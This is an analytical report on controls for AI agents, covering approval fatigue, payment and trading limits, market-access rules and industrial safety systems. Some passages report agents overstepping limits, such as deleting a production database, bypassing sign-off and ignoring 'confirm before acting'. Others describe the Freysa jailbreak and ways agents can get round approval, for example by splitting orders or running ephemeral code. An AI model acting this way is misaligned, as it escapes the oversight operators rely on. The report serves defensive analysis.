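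Traces of AI use in a project don't show how much of the work the AI did. A developer who asked an agent to fix one line can leave the same trace as one who let it write everything, while code copied from a chatbot leaves no trace. Stein compared the results with those of a commercial AI-text detector on 197 projects. Stein's method flagged 28% of the projects, the detector flagged 43%, and the two gave the same result for 53%. The comparison doesn't validate Stein's labels, because two unrelated tests with those rates would also give the same result about 53% of the time. It doesn't refute them either, because the detector examined the projects' documentation, which may have a different author, human or AI, from the code.

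As tools become easier to build, anyone who approves them one by one comes under pressure. Suppose the waterworks' security team can review five connectors a month, and the staff used to propose three. With coding agents, the staff propose 12. The backlog then grows by seven a month and reaches 84 after a year, unless the team reviews each connector less carefully or rejects most of them unread.

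A more basic problem is that an agent may never submit its tool for review. An agent with a code runner and network access to the control system can write a ten-line program that changes a pump setting, run it once and delete it. The list of approved tools would contain only the code runner. Stein warns that monitoring public tools will also stop being useful if agents build their own as needed.

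A list of approved tools can still limit an agent's access if none of the tools can run new code or operate arbitrary software. If the agent needs a code runner, the waterworks has to make sure the code cannot reach the pumps or the bank. OpenAI isolated code in a similar way in 2023 by keeping its code interpreter offline.

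## How human approval weakens with use

A waterworks that cannot list every tool its agent might use can still make the agent ask a person for approval before acting. This protects the pumps only if the person reads each request, understands its effect and refuses the harmful ones. Several studies in 2026 tested how well people do this, and the results were mostly poor.

### What happens at an approval step

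An approval step starts with a trigger, a rule in the software that pauses the agent before certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a broad trigger, under which the coding agent by default needed the user's approval for every file write and shell command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies a web agent with a narrower trigger, which asks only before actions it cannot reverse. Narrowing the trigger reduces the number of requests to approve harmless actions, but it lets through any dangerous action that the software fails to recognize.

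An approval request describes the agent's next step but may reveal little about its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

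Even a clear description of an action can mislead the user who has to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

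A coding agent can usually wait for an answer, but a request to operate a pump may need a deadline. If no answer by then counts as a refusal, the step "fails closed", meaning that it denies access when a check is missing, late or broken. For example, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code ends a run that has no user interface if it has to refer a decision to a person. If silence counts as consent instead, the operator has only a veto, and the agent acts alone whenever the operator is busy.

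### More requests than anyone can read

Suppose the waterworks' agent asks for approval 1,200 times a day and an operator needs 30 seconds for each request. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, so an operator who does nothing else for an eight-hour shift leaves 240 requests unanswered. The waterworks can add staff, group the requests, let the agent do more without asking, or approve requests without reading them.

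Adding a second operator keeps the rule intact, because someone still reads every request, but it also makes the rule more expensive, which gives the company a stronger reason to drop it. If the operators split the queue, neither sees everything the agent does, so a sequence like the one with the invoices becomes harder to spot.

Grouping the requests in batches of 20 leaves 60 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, these take half an hour, but the operator spends only 1.5 seconds per action. Batching preserves the rule only if one judgment covers the whole batch, as with a plan to lower a district's water pressure in 20 small steps. People may look harder at plans than at single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users probably rejected some of those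 plans only because they were inefficient, and an agent might not follow the plan the user approved.

Raising the threshold for approval narrows the rule. If the agent has to ask only about changes in pump speed above 5%, and these make up a tenth of the requests, the operator needs just one hour a day to review them, and the agent makes the other 1,080 changes alone. The rule has eroded if the waterworks raised the threshold only because it had too few operators, unless it has also tested small changes and found them safe. Small changes can add up, so the waterworks would also need a limit on the total change, like the one in Joo and Kim's experiment.

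A reviewer who approves 1,200 requests a day without reading them, at two seconds a click, spends about 40 minutes doing so, and the written rule requiring approval stays the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. An auditor, or a regulator enforcing a legal duty of human oversight, would still find 1,200 recorded approvals for each day.

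Thirty seconds is a realistic figure. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 1,200 requests at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 23 seconds | 7.8 hours |
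| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 39 seconds | 12.9 hours |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24% | 33 seconds | 11.1 hours |

Only the first two screens would let one operator finish within a shift, and people who used them approved about half of the unsafe requests. The last screen may be better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. Real operators know their plant and have more at stake than these volunteers, which should help them. But far fewer than half of the requests they see would be unsafe, so they would have less reason to expect one.

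### Anthropic's data on experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes millions of interactions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On the public API, which customers use to build their own agents, they could see only individual tool calls, and they sampled 998,481 of these. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

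Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude's longest runs also grew, where a run ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Runs at the 99.9th percentile went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so this growth concerns a small minority of runs.

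These trends would make sense if people gave up approving actions as they used an agent more, but they have other possible causes. New users have to approve each action until they change a setting, so some of the increase may come from people discovering the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have wanted more automation from the start. A user who has watched an agent do the same kind of task hundreds of times has some evidence that it is safe, so part of the change may be justified.

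On the public API, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes mistook calls with no human involvement for ones that had it. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the waterworks' 1,200 daily requests would be irreversible, and an operator could review them in two and a half hours, at 15 minutes each. But nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Water released from a reservoir is harder to recover, so the irreversible share at a waterworks could be much higher.

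### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company connects this with approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone cannot show that users are inattentive, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 70 and a reviewer who refuses 70 at random both approve 93% of requests, but the second lets through about 65 of the harmful ones.

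Telling these reviewers apart requires planting requests known to be harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. They may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose. Several vendors now offer automated approval, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making this its default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. Programmer Simon Willison wants more independent evidence for the announcement's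 security claims but accepts its main point about human approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behavior.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, found similar but less extreme behavior. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share is probably higher.

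*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

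Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually stopped 60% of these. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They saw 39% fewer prompts but stopped only 40% of the excessive actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and they usually said yes when it did. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people might want.

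### Automation bias and fading skills

People can also read a harmful request and still approve it because they trust the system that made it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains, in the context of pathology, that researchers can measure this bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice.

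The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. In approval steps, refusing also takes more effort than approving. An operator can approve a proposed pump speed with one click, but refusing it may mean working out a better one.

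The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three other studies of this kind found only weak signs of bias. Much of the clearer evidence of bias came from online workers who had little reason to take care. A trained waterworks operator may therefore resist bad advice better than most experiments suggest, at least while there are few enough requests to read.

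*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. An operator who has only clicked "approve" for two years may no longer know what a sensible pump speed is. The paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI, so it is still uncertain how quickly this happens with agents.

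### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic's researchers think experienced users still supervise Claude. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some support for this. Supervising a web agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although it also narrowed their attention.

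However, interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

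Intervention prevents permanent harm only if

time to notice + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is irreversible.

If an agent acts every ten seconds and an operator checks on it every 15 minutes, a mistake goes unseen for 7.5 minutes on average, during which the agent takes another 45 actions. Like an off-switch, such checks are enough only for mistakes the operator can still undo.

The operator may also look at the screen and miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people using a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident.

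*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly reported incidents, including several in which intervention came too late. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Public reports don't show how often this happens.

Requiring approval in advance would have helped in such cases only if the agent could not avoid it. Wang and colleagues also describe an Amazon agent, Kiro, that inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Yan recounts another case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting emails anyway and did not stop when told to.

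Fast or irreversible actions therefore need approval in advance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the waterworks, this means requiring approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage and keeping the number of requests low enough for an operator to read each one.

The waterworks can also check whether its operators are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and planting wrong proposals that the software stops from taking effect. If the waterworks planted one a day and its operators caught all of the first 59, it could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of mistakes like those it planted. It would have to repeat the test regularly, because their attention could later decline.

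## Payments and trading

A bank can often reverse a card payment, so a mistaken purchase usually does less lasting damage than a wrongly opened valve. This is probably one reason companies let AI agents spend money more freely than they let them run machinery. Card payments also have an existing safeguard, since every purchase passes through several companies that can refuse it.

### An agent's purchase, step by step

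Suppose the waterworks asks an agent to buy a replacement pressure sensor for at most $200. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that details how such a purchase should proceed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a "credential provider" that supplies the means of payment, and a "trusted surface", which is the screen where the buyer gives consent.

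The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that controlled the consent screen could show the buyer a price of $20 and collect a signature for $200.

The buyer's consent consists of two signed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. A hash ties both to the merchant's signed copy of the basket. This short code changes if anyone alters an item or a price. If the buyer is present, they see and approve the final basket. If the buyer will be absent, they approve "open" mandates beforehand, which set constraints such as a maximum price and name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later chooses a basket and signs the final mandates with that key. A trusted agent company can also vouch for the buyer's consent, in which case the merchant and the bank rely on that company's word.

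The credential provider checks the payment mandate against the constraints and releases a restricted credential. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol has a similar step. The example in the protocol's *Delegate payment* ties a one-time allowance to a named merchant and a single checkout session, so a thief could not spend it at another shop. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent's side can revoke its token at any time. Visa describes tokens that work only for the agent they were issued to, and a service that authenticates users whenever they tell an agent to buy something.

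The merchant then checks that the basket is the one it signed and meets the buyer's constraints. The Agentic Commerce Protocol also lets merchants accept or decline transactions agent by agent. Finally, the processor submits the payment, and the bank that issued the card can still refuse it. According to an interview in The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks*, 99% of Mastercard's issuers can support agent tokens. Actual use started small, with Visa and its partners completing "hundreds" of controlled agent purchases by late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout*.

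If the buyer disputes the purchase, the mandates and signed receipts are evidence of what each party saw and approved. AP2 specifies how to verify this evidence but not how to resolve the dispute. In OpenAI and Stripe's scheme, the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks (refunds forced through the card network), according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, reports that Visa's rules require cardholders to acknowledge responsibility, but that public dispute guides have no reason code specific to agents.

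That gap matters because the mandates prove only what the buyer authorized. Suppose the waterworks' constraints are "pressure sensor, up to $200", and the agent buys a $199 sensor with the wrong thread. The purchase passes every check, and the waterworks' complaint fits neither of the usual grounds for a chargeback, which are fraud and goods that don't match their description. Nobody stole the card, and the seller described the sensor accurately.

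AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't use one authorization for several baskets. This rule relies on the agent's own side to follow it, although the agent is the party that AP2 treats as untrusted. It would be safer for the credential provider to record used mandates and refuse repeats.

### From confirmed purchases to absent buyers

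OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the US in September 2025. Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid the merchant inside ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). The first version of AP2 came out the same month. Payments Dive reported that it already covered purchases with no human present, so the industry was designing for absent buyers from the beginning.

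Working versions followed in spring 2026. In March, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents it as a way to show that an agent did what its user asked "and nothing more". On April 28, Google released version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with "Human Not Present" payments. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets authentication standards, is now developing specifications from both companies' contributions.

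On May 27, the US broker Robinhood launched a credit card for AI agents. The customer connects an agent to a separate virtual card and sets a spending limit that the agent can't change. According to Robinhood (2026), customers can choose to approve each purchase or let the agent buy automatically. In June, Mastercard announced a service for continuous payments between machines. Mastercard says the service works with cards and stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar).

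Within about eight months, mass-market products went from requiring the buyer to confirm each purchase to letting an agent buy while the buyer is asleep. The announcements describe new controls in some detail but give no figures for how often agents buy the wrong thing. By this report's test, the approval rule eroded. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a spending limit stays equally strict over thousands of purchases, while human approvers become less careful.

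Commercial pressure sometimes reduced AI models' access to payments. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout and moved purchases to checkouts that run through specific plugins. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* quotes Shopify's president as saying that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Few merchants had wanted Instant Checkout, and OpenAI did not scale it back for safety reasons.

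European law makes it harder for an agent to pay when the buyer is absent. Since 2019, EU rules on "strong customer authentication" have required two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments. For remote payments, the approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. A buyer who authorizes an agent on Monday to find a sensor by Friday does not yet know the amount or the payee. TinyFish reports that Visa meets the authentication requirement with passkeys, cryptographic logins stored on the buyer's device, and that more than 30 European card issuers are taking part.

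### Brokers that let agents trade

Robinhood opened stock trading to agents on the same day as its card. Customers connected an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through MCP. The agent could place orders only in a dedicated account, so the customer decided how much money it could trade. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent could read the positions, balances, transactions and account numbers for all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Trading limits do not protect that information from a malicious instruction or a careless AI provider.

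According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could at first place only long equity orders, which means buying shares and selling ones they already held. One tool let the agent simulate an order and see warnings, and a separate tool placed the order. The agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to.

Four months later, Robinhood put agents in its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes the current controls.

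| | May 2026 | From late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Customers able to connect their own agent | All customers |
| Which agent | Any outside agent that supports MCP | Built-in OpenAI and Anthropic models, or an outside agent |
| What it trades | Shares only | Disclosures now also cover options and cryptocurrency |
| Approval of trades | Depends on how the customer instructs the agent | On by default |
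| Money within reach | A dedicated account | A dedicated account |

Robinhood tightened the default while making access far wider. The expected move into options could also remove the most useful limit, which is that customers can lose only what they deposit. A customer who lets an agent buy shares with $1,000 in a dedicated account can lose at most $1,000. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so this limit would no longer hold if agents could use them.

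Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts before the September rollout, and that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Most of these transactions are presumably requests for prices and balances. But if even one in 20 is a trade, a customer with approvals turned on would be asked to approve ten trades a day. The new "Loops", which trade on a schedule or overnight, appeal mainly to customers who don't want to be asked to approve trades.

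Other firms offer similar access with less publicity. Roberts names the brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, all of which let users connect their own agents through MCP.

Robinhood advertised its service as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs". This is a serious argument for relaxing a ban, because if customers are already giving agents their full login, an official connection to a separate account reduces what the agents can reach. The argument is weaker for the September rollout, which offered agents to millions of people who had never tried a workaround.

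### What financial regulators have said

US regulators have mostly applied old rules to the new products. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, says its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority. It suggests firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents do, but it sets no limits. The guidance is also written for firms that use AI, whereas at Robinhood in May the customer supplied the agent.

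The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has favored a light approach. In September 2025, its chairman, Paul Atkins, spoke of "agentic finance" and called for commonsense guardrails that would not slow innovation, according to Charltons Quantum's summary of the speech, *United States SEC Chairman Paul S. Atkins Highlights Role of Artificial Intelligence*. At a roundtable in March 2026, he said he could not hope to resolve such sweeping questions in the time he had (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*).

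In June, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions, including whether the SEC had approved any of these launches, whether it required funding or order-size limits, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They were reacting partly to Robinhood's disclaimer that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. When Roberts wrote in late September, it was still unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

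The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said in May 2024 that investment firms remain responsible for their decisions whether people or AI tools make them. EU law prohibits brokers from giving clients direct electronic access to an exchange without preset trading and credit limits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said it will rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI, including agents, could change retail finance.

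### The market access rule

The US counterpart to the EU limit is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It is the closest thing in finance to a separation rule that regulators imposed against the wishes of high-speed trading customers.

Only brokers and other members can send orders to a US stock exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let trading firms use the broker's identifier to send orders to the exchange without passing them through the broker's systems. The trading firms wanted this "unfiltered" or "naked" access because the broker's checks slightly delayed their orders. But a faulty program could send orders worth far more than the firm could pay for, leaving the broker responsible.

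Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with market access to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have a price or size that looks mistaken. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

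The same checks apply to an order that a language model wrote. The order still has to reach the exchange through a broker, which must run the checks whether or not anyone supervises the model.

The rule has lasted, and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still gives it its own section. The rule probably survived competition because the checks are fast and every broker has to run them, so a broker that complies doesn't lose customers to one that doesn't.

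### Knight Capital

Controls can fail even when a rule requires them. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with Rule 15c3-5.

According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. That function was meant to send out small orders until the customer's order was filled, but a change years earlier had disconnected it from the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending them. The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

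Knight checked orders before they entered the router but not after they left. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million position limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Human oversight failed too. Before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

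In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC found that Knight had violated the rule because it had no adequate control immediately before orders left for the market, no adequate procedures for installing and testing code, and no effective review of its controls. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The Knight case is evidence against relying on liability alone. The firm bore almost the whole loss itself, which nearly destroyed it, so it had a strong financial reason to be careful, but it didn't know how likely the failure was. A hard limit on the router's output would have worked without that knowledge. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so even a limit that took a full minute to act would have prevented most of the loss.

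### What a spending limit caps

An agent allowed to make five purchases a day of up to $200 each can spend up to $1,000 a day from one account, or $30,000 in a month if nobody checks the account. A monthly limit, such as the one Robinhood offers on its card, is therefore a useful addition.

Suppose 100,000 people use agents that run on the same model, each with a spending limit of $1,000 a day. If a faulty update or a widely copied malicious web page makes every agent spend its full allowance on something worthless, the users lose $100 million in a day without any account exceeding its limit.

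The size of the worst loss depends on whether the accounts fail together. Suppose each of 100,000 accounts has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and each failure loses $1,000. If the failures are independent, about 100 accounts fail each day and lose a total of $100,000. The daily total rarely strays far from that, so a payment company can budget for it. If all the accounts share one fault, the average loss is still $100,000 a day, but it comes as a single loss of $100 million about once every three years.

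A company that sees all the accounts, such as the card network or the model's developer, could limit their combined spending. If the 100,000 agents normally spend $2 million a day in total, pausing them at $6 million could save most of the $100 million. The pause would also stop some legitimate purchases on a busy shopping day, and a developer might set the threshold high to avoid complaints. The payment schemes' published limits apply only to a single purchase, seller or user.

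In trading, correlated mistakes also harm people who don't use agents. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data may react to the same signals in the same way and amplify market stress. Robinhood's demonstration offered a choice of three models. If 150,000 accounts using one of them each sold $1,000 of the same small company's shares in the same minute, the $150 million of orders could crash the price for every shareholder. Rule 15c3-5 might not stop this, because each customer's order is tiny, although the broker's overall threshold could. As another defense, US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast, and halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. These pauses are triggered by price, so they apply whether people or agents are selling.

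*AI's Next Flash Crash?* (Dempster, 2026) argues that brokers' controls must evolve, in the words of its subtitle, "before the market forces them to". Stephanie Dempster is responsible for AI automation at the broker TradeStation.

### Ways round the limits

These controls work only if the agent pays through a scheme that enforces them. The agent may be able to pay in other ways, including through some of the 1,578 payment-capable MCP servers that Stein counted.

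An agent that must ask before spending more than $200 can avoid asking by splitting a purchase, for example by buying $900 of parts as five orders of $180. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, simply because it has learned that large orders get held up and small ones are quicker. A limit on total daily spending catches this, as does a check that adds up orders to the same seller. Similarly, EU payment law lets banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until the skipped payments exceed €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which count the bank uses. US banks must add up a customer's cash transactions within a day when they apply the $10,000 reporting threshold, and deliberately splitting cash to avoid a report is a crime. The credit thresholds in Rule 15c3-5 also apply to a customer's total.

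Each of these controls covers only one bank, card or broker, so an agent with three cards can spend up to the daily limit on each. The waterworks can prevent this by giving the agent only one source of money.

**Using the customer's own login.** An agent that pays through a clerk's browser session needs no mandate or agent token. Authentication linked to the amount and payee is the best existing control, provided the agent can't read the confirmation code. TinyFish describes a Visa protocol that helps merchants distinguish verified agents from unverified traffic, and Stripe gives sellers a score for how likely it is that a bot is using a credential. But the operator of an unverified agent has a reason to make it look human. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser.

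The customer may also lose legal protection. Under US rules on electronic transfers, when consumers give another person their login, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unsettled how this rule applies when consumers give their login to software.

**Paying in cryptocurrency.** Anyone who holds a wallet's private key, including an agent, can send the wallet's contents anywhere, and no bank can refuse the transfer or reverse it afterwards. Exchanges check the identities of customers who convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money, and the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze addresses, but both usually act after the money has moved. A wallet's code can include a spending limit, which works much like a broker's check if the agent doesn't hold the key that changes the limit. Otherwise, the only cap is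 the amount in the wallet.

Most of the publicly documented losses come from this last route, partly because anyone can inspect transfers on a blockchain, while banks keep theirs private. In November 2024, developers ran a contest in which an agent named Freysa controlled a prize pool and had instructions never to release it. People paid for attempts to make it release the money. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the model that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it, and won about $47,000. One message could override the rule because it existed only in the model's instructions.

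In February 2026, a stranger on X asked the AI agent Lobstar Wilde for a small gift of cryptocurrency, and the agent sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $250,000 on paper. A wallet limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked it.

Agents can also lose money through trades that break no rule. In late 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on their own. Four of them lost money over about two weeks, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Much better models have since replaced these six, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. No model could lose more than its $10,000, because Nof1 gave it access to nothing else.

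## Industrial control systems and physical machinery

Industrial machinery has no equivalent of the bank that can refuse an AI agent's payment. A plant relies instead on several layers of equipment between its office computers and its machinery, and on a separate safety system that shuts down the process if the process becomes dangerous. Rules that keep AI models away from machinery work mainly by keeping these parts separate.

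### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers describe the layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the machinery at level 0 to the business systems at levels 4 and 5. The uses of AI below come from the guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025.

| Level | Equipment | Example at a waterworks | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | A pressure gauge and a pump | Supplying data to train models |
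| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that each run part of the process | The PLC that holds a pump at its set speed | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or help keep a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems and operators' screens | The screen where an operator changes the speed | Early warning of faulty equipment |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings | A year of readings from every pump | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
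| 4 and 5: business systems | Office and corporate networks | Billing, purchasing and email | Language models and agents that analyze data or improve workflows |

An instruction from the office normally has to pass through each level to reach the pump. Firewalls control traffic between levels. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is especially important because the office network handles email and web pages from outsiders. Many plants put a buffer network there, where the two sides can exchange files without connecting directly.

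The equipment below that boundary often accepts commands from any sender. According to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), Modbus, the most widely used protocol for industrial sensors and actuators, has no built-in security. Any device on the same network can write to a controller that uses it. A secure version exists, but few plants have adopted it. In a plant without it, an AI agent that reached the lower levels of the network could change a pump's speed without a password, so a rule that depends on credentials would not stop it.

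### The system that shuts a process down

Plants with dangerous processes also have a safety instrumented system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes this system as able to halt a process when it detects unsafe conditions. For example, if the pressure in a chemical tank passes a limit, the safety system might close the inlet valve, whatever the ordinary controls are doing.

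An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes US investigators as saying that safety systems do not directly control the industrial process. Disabling one therefore does no immediate harm, and people may not notice until the ordinary controls also fail.

This is why the two systems need to be independent. Suppose the ordinary controls let the tank's pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they happen together about once in 10,000 years. But if one attacker or one faulty AI agent can alter both systems, they can fail together, and in the worst case every dangerous rise in pressure leads to an accident.

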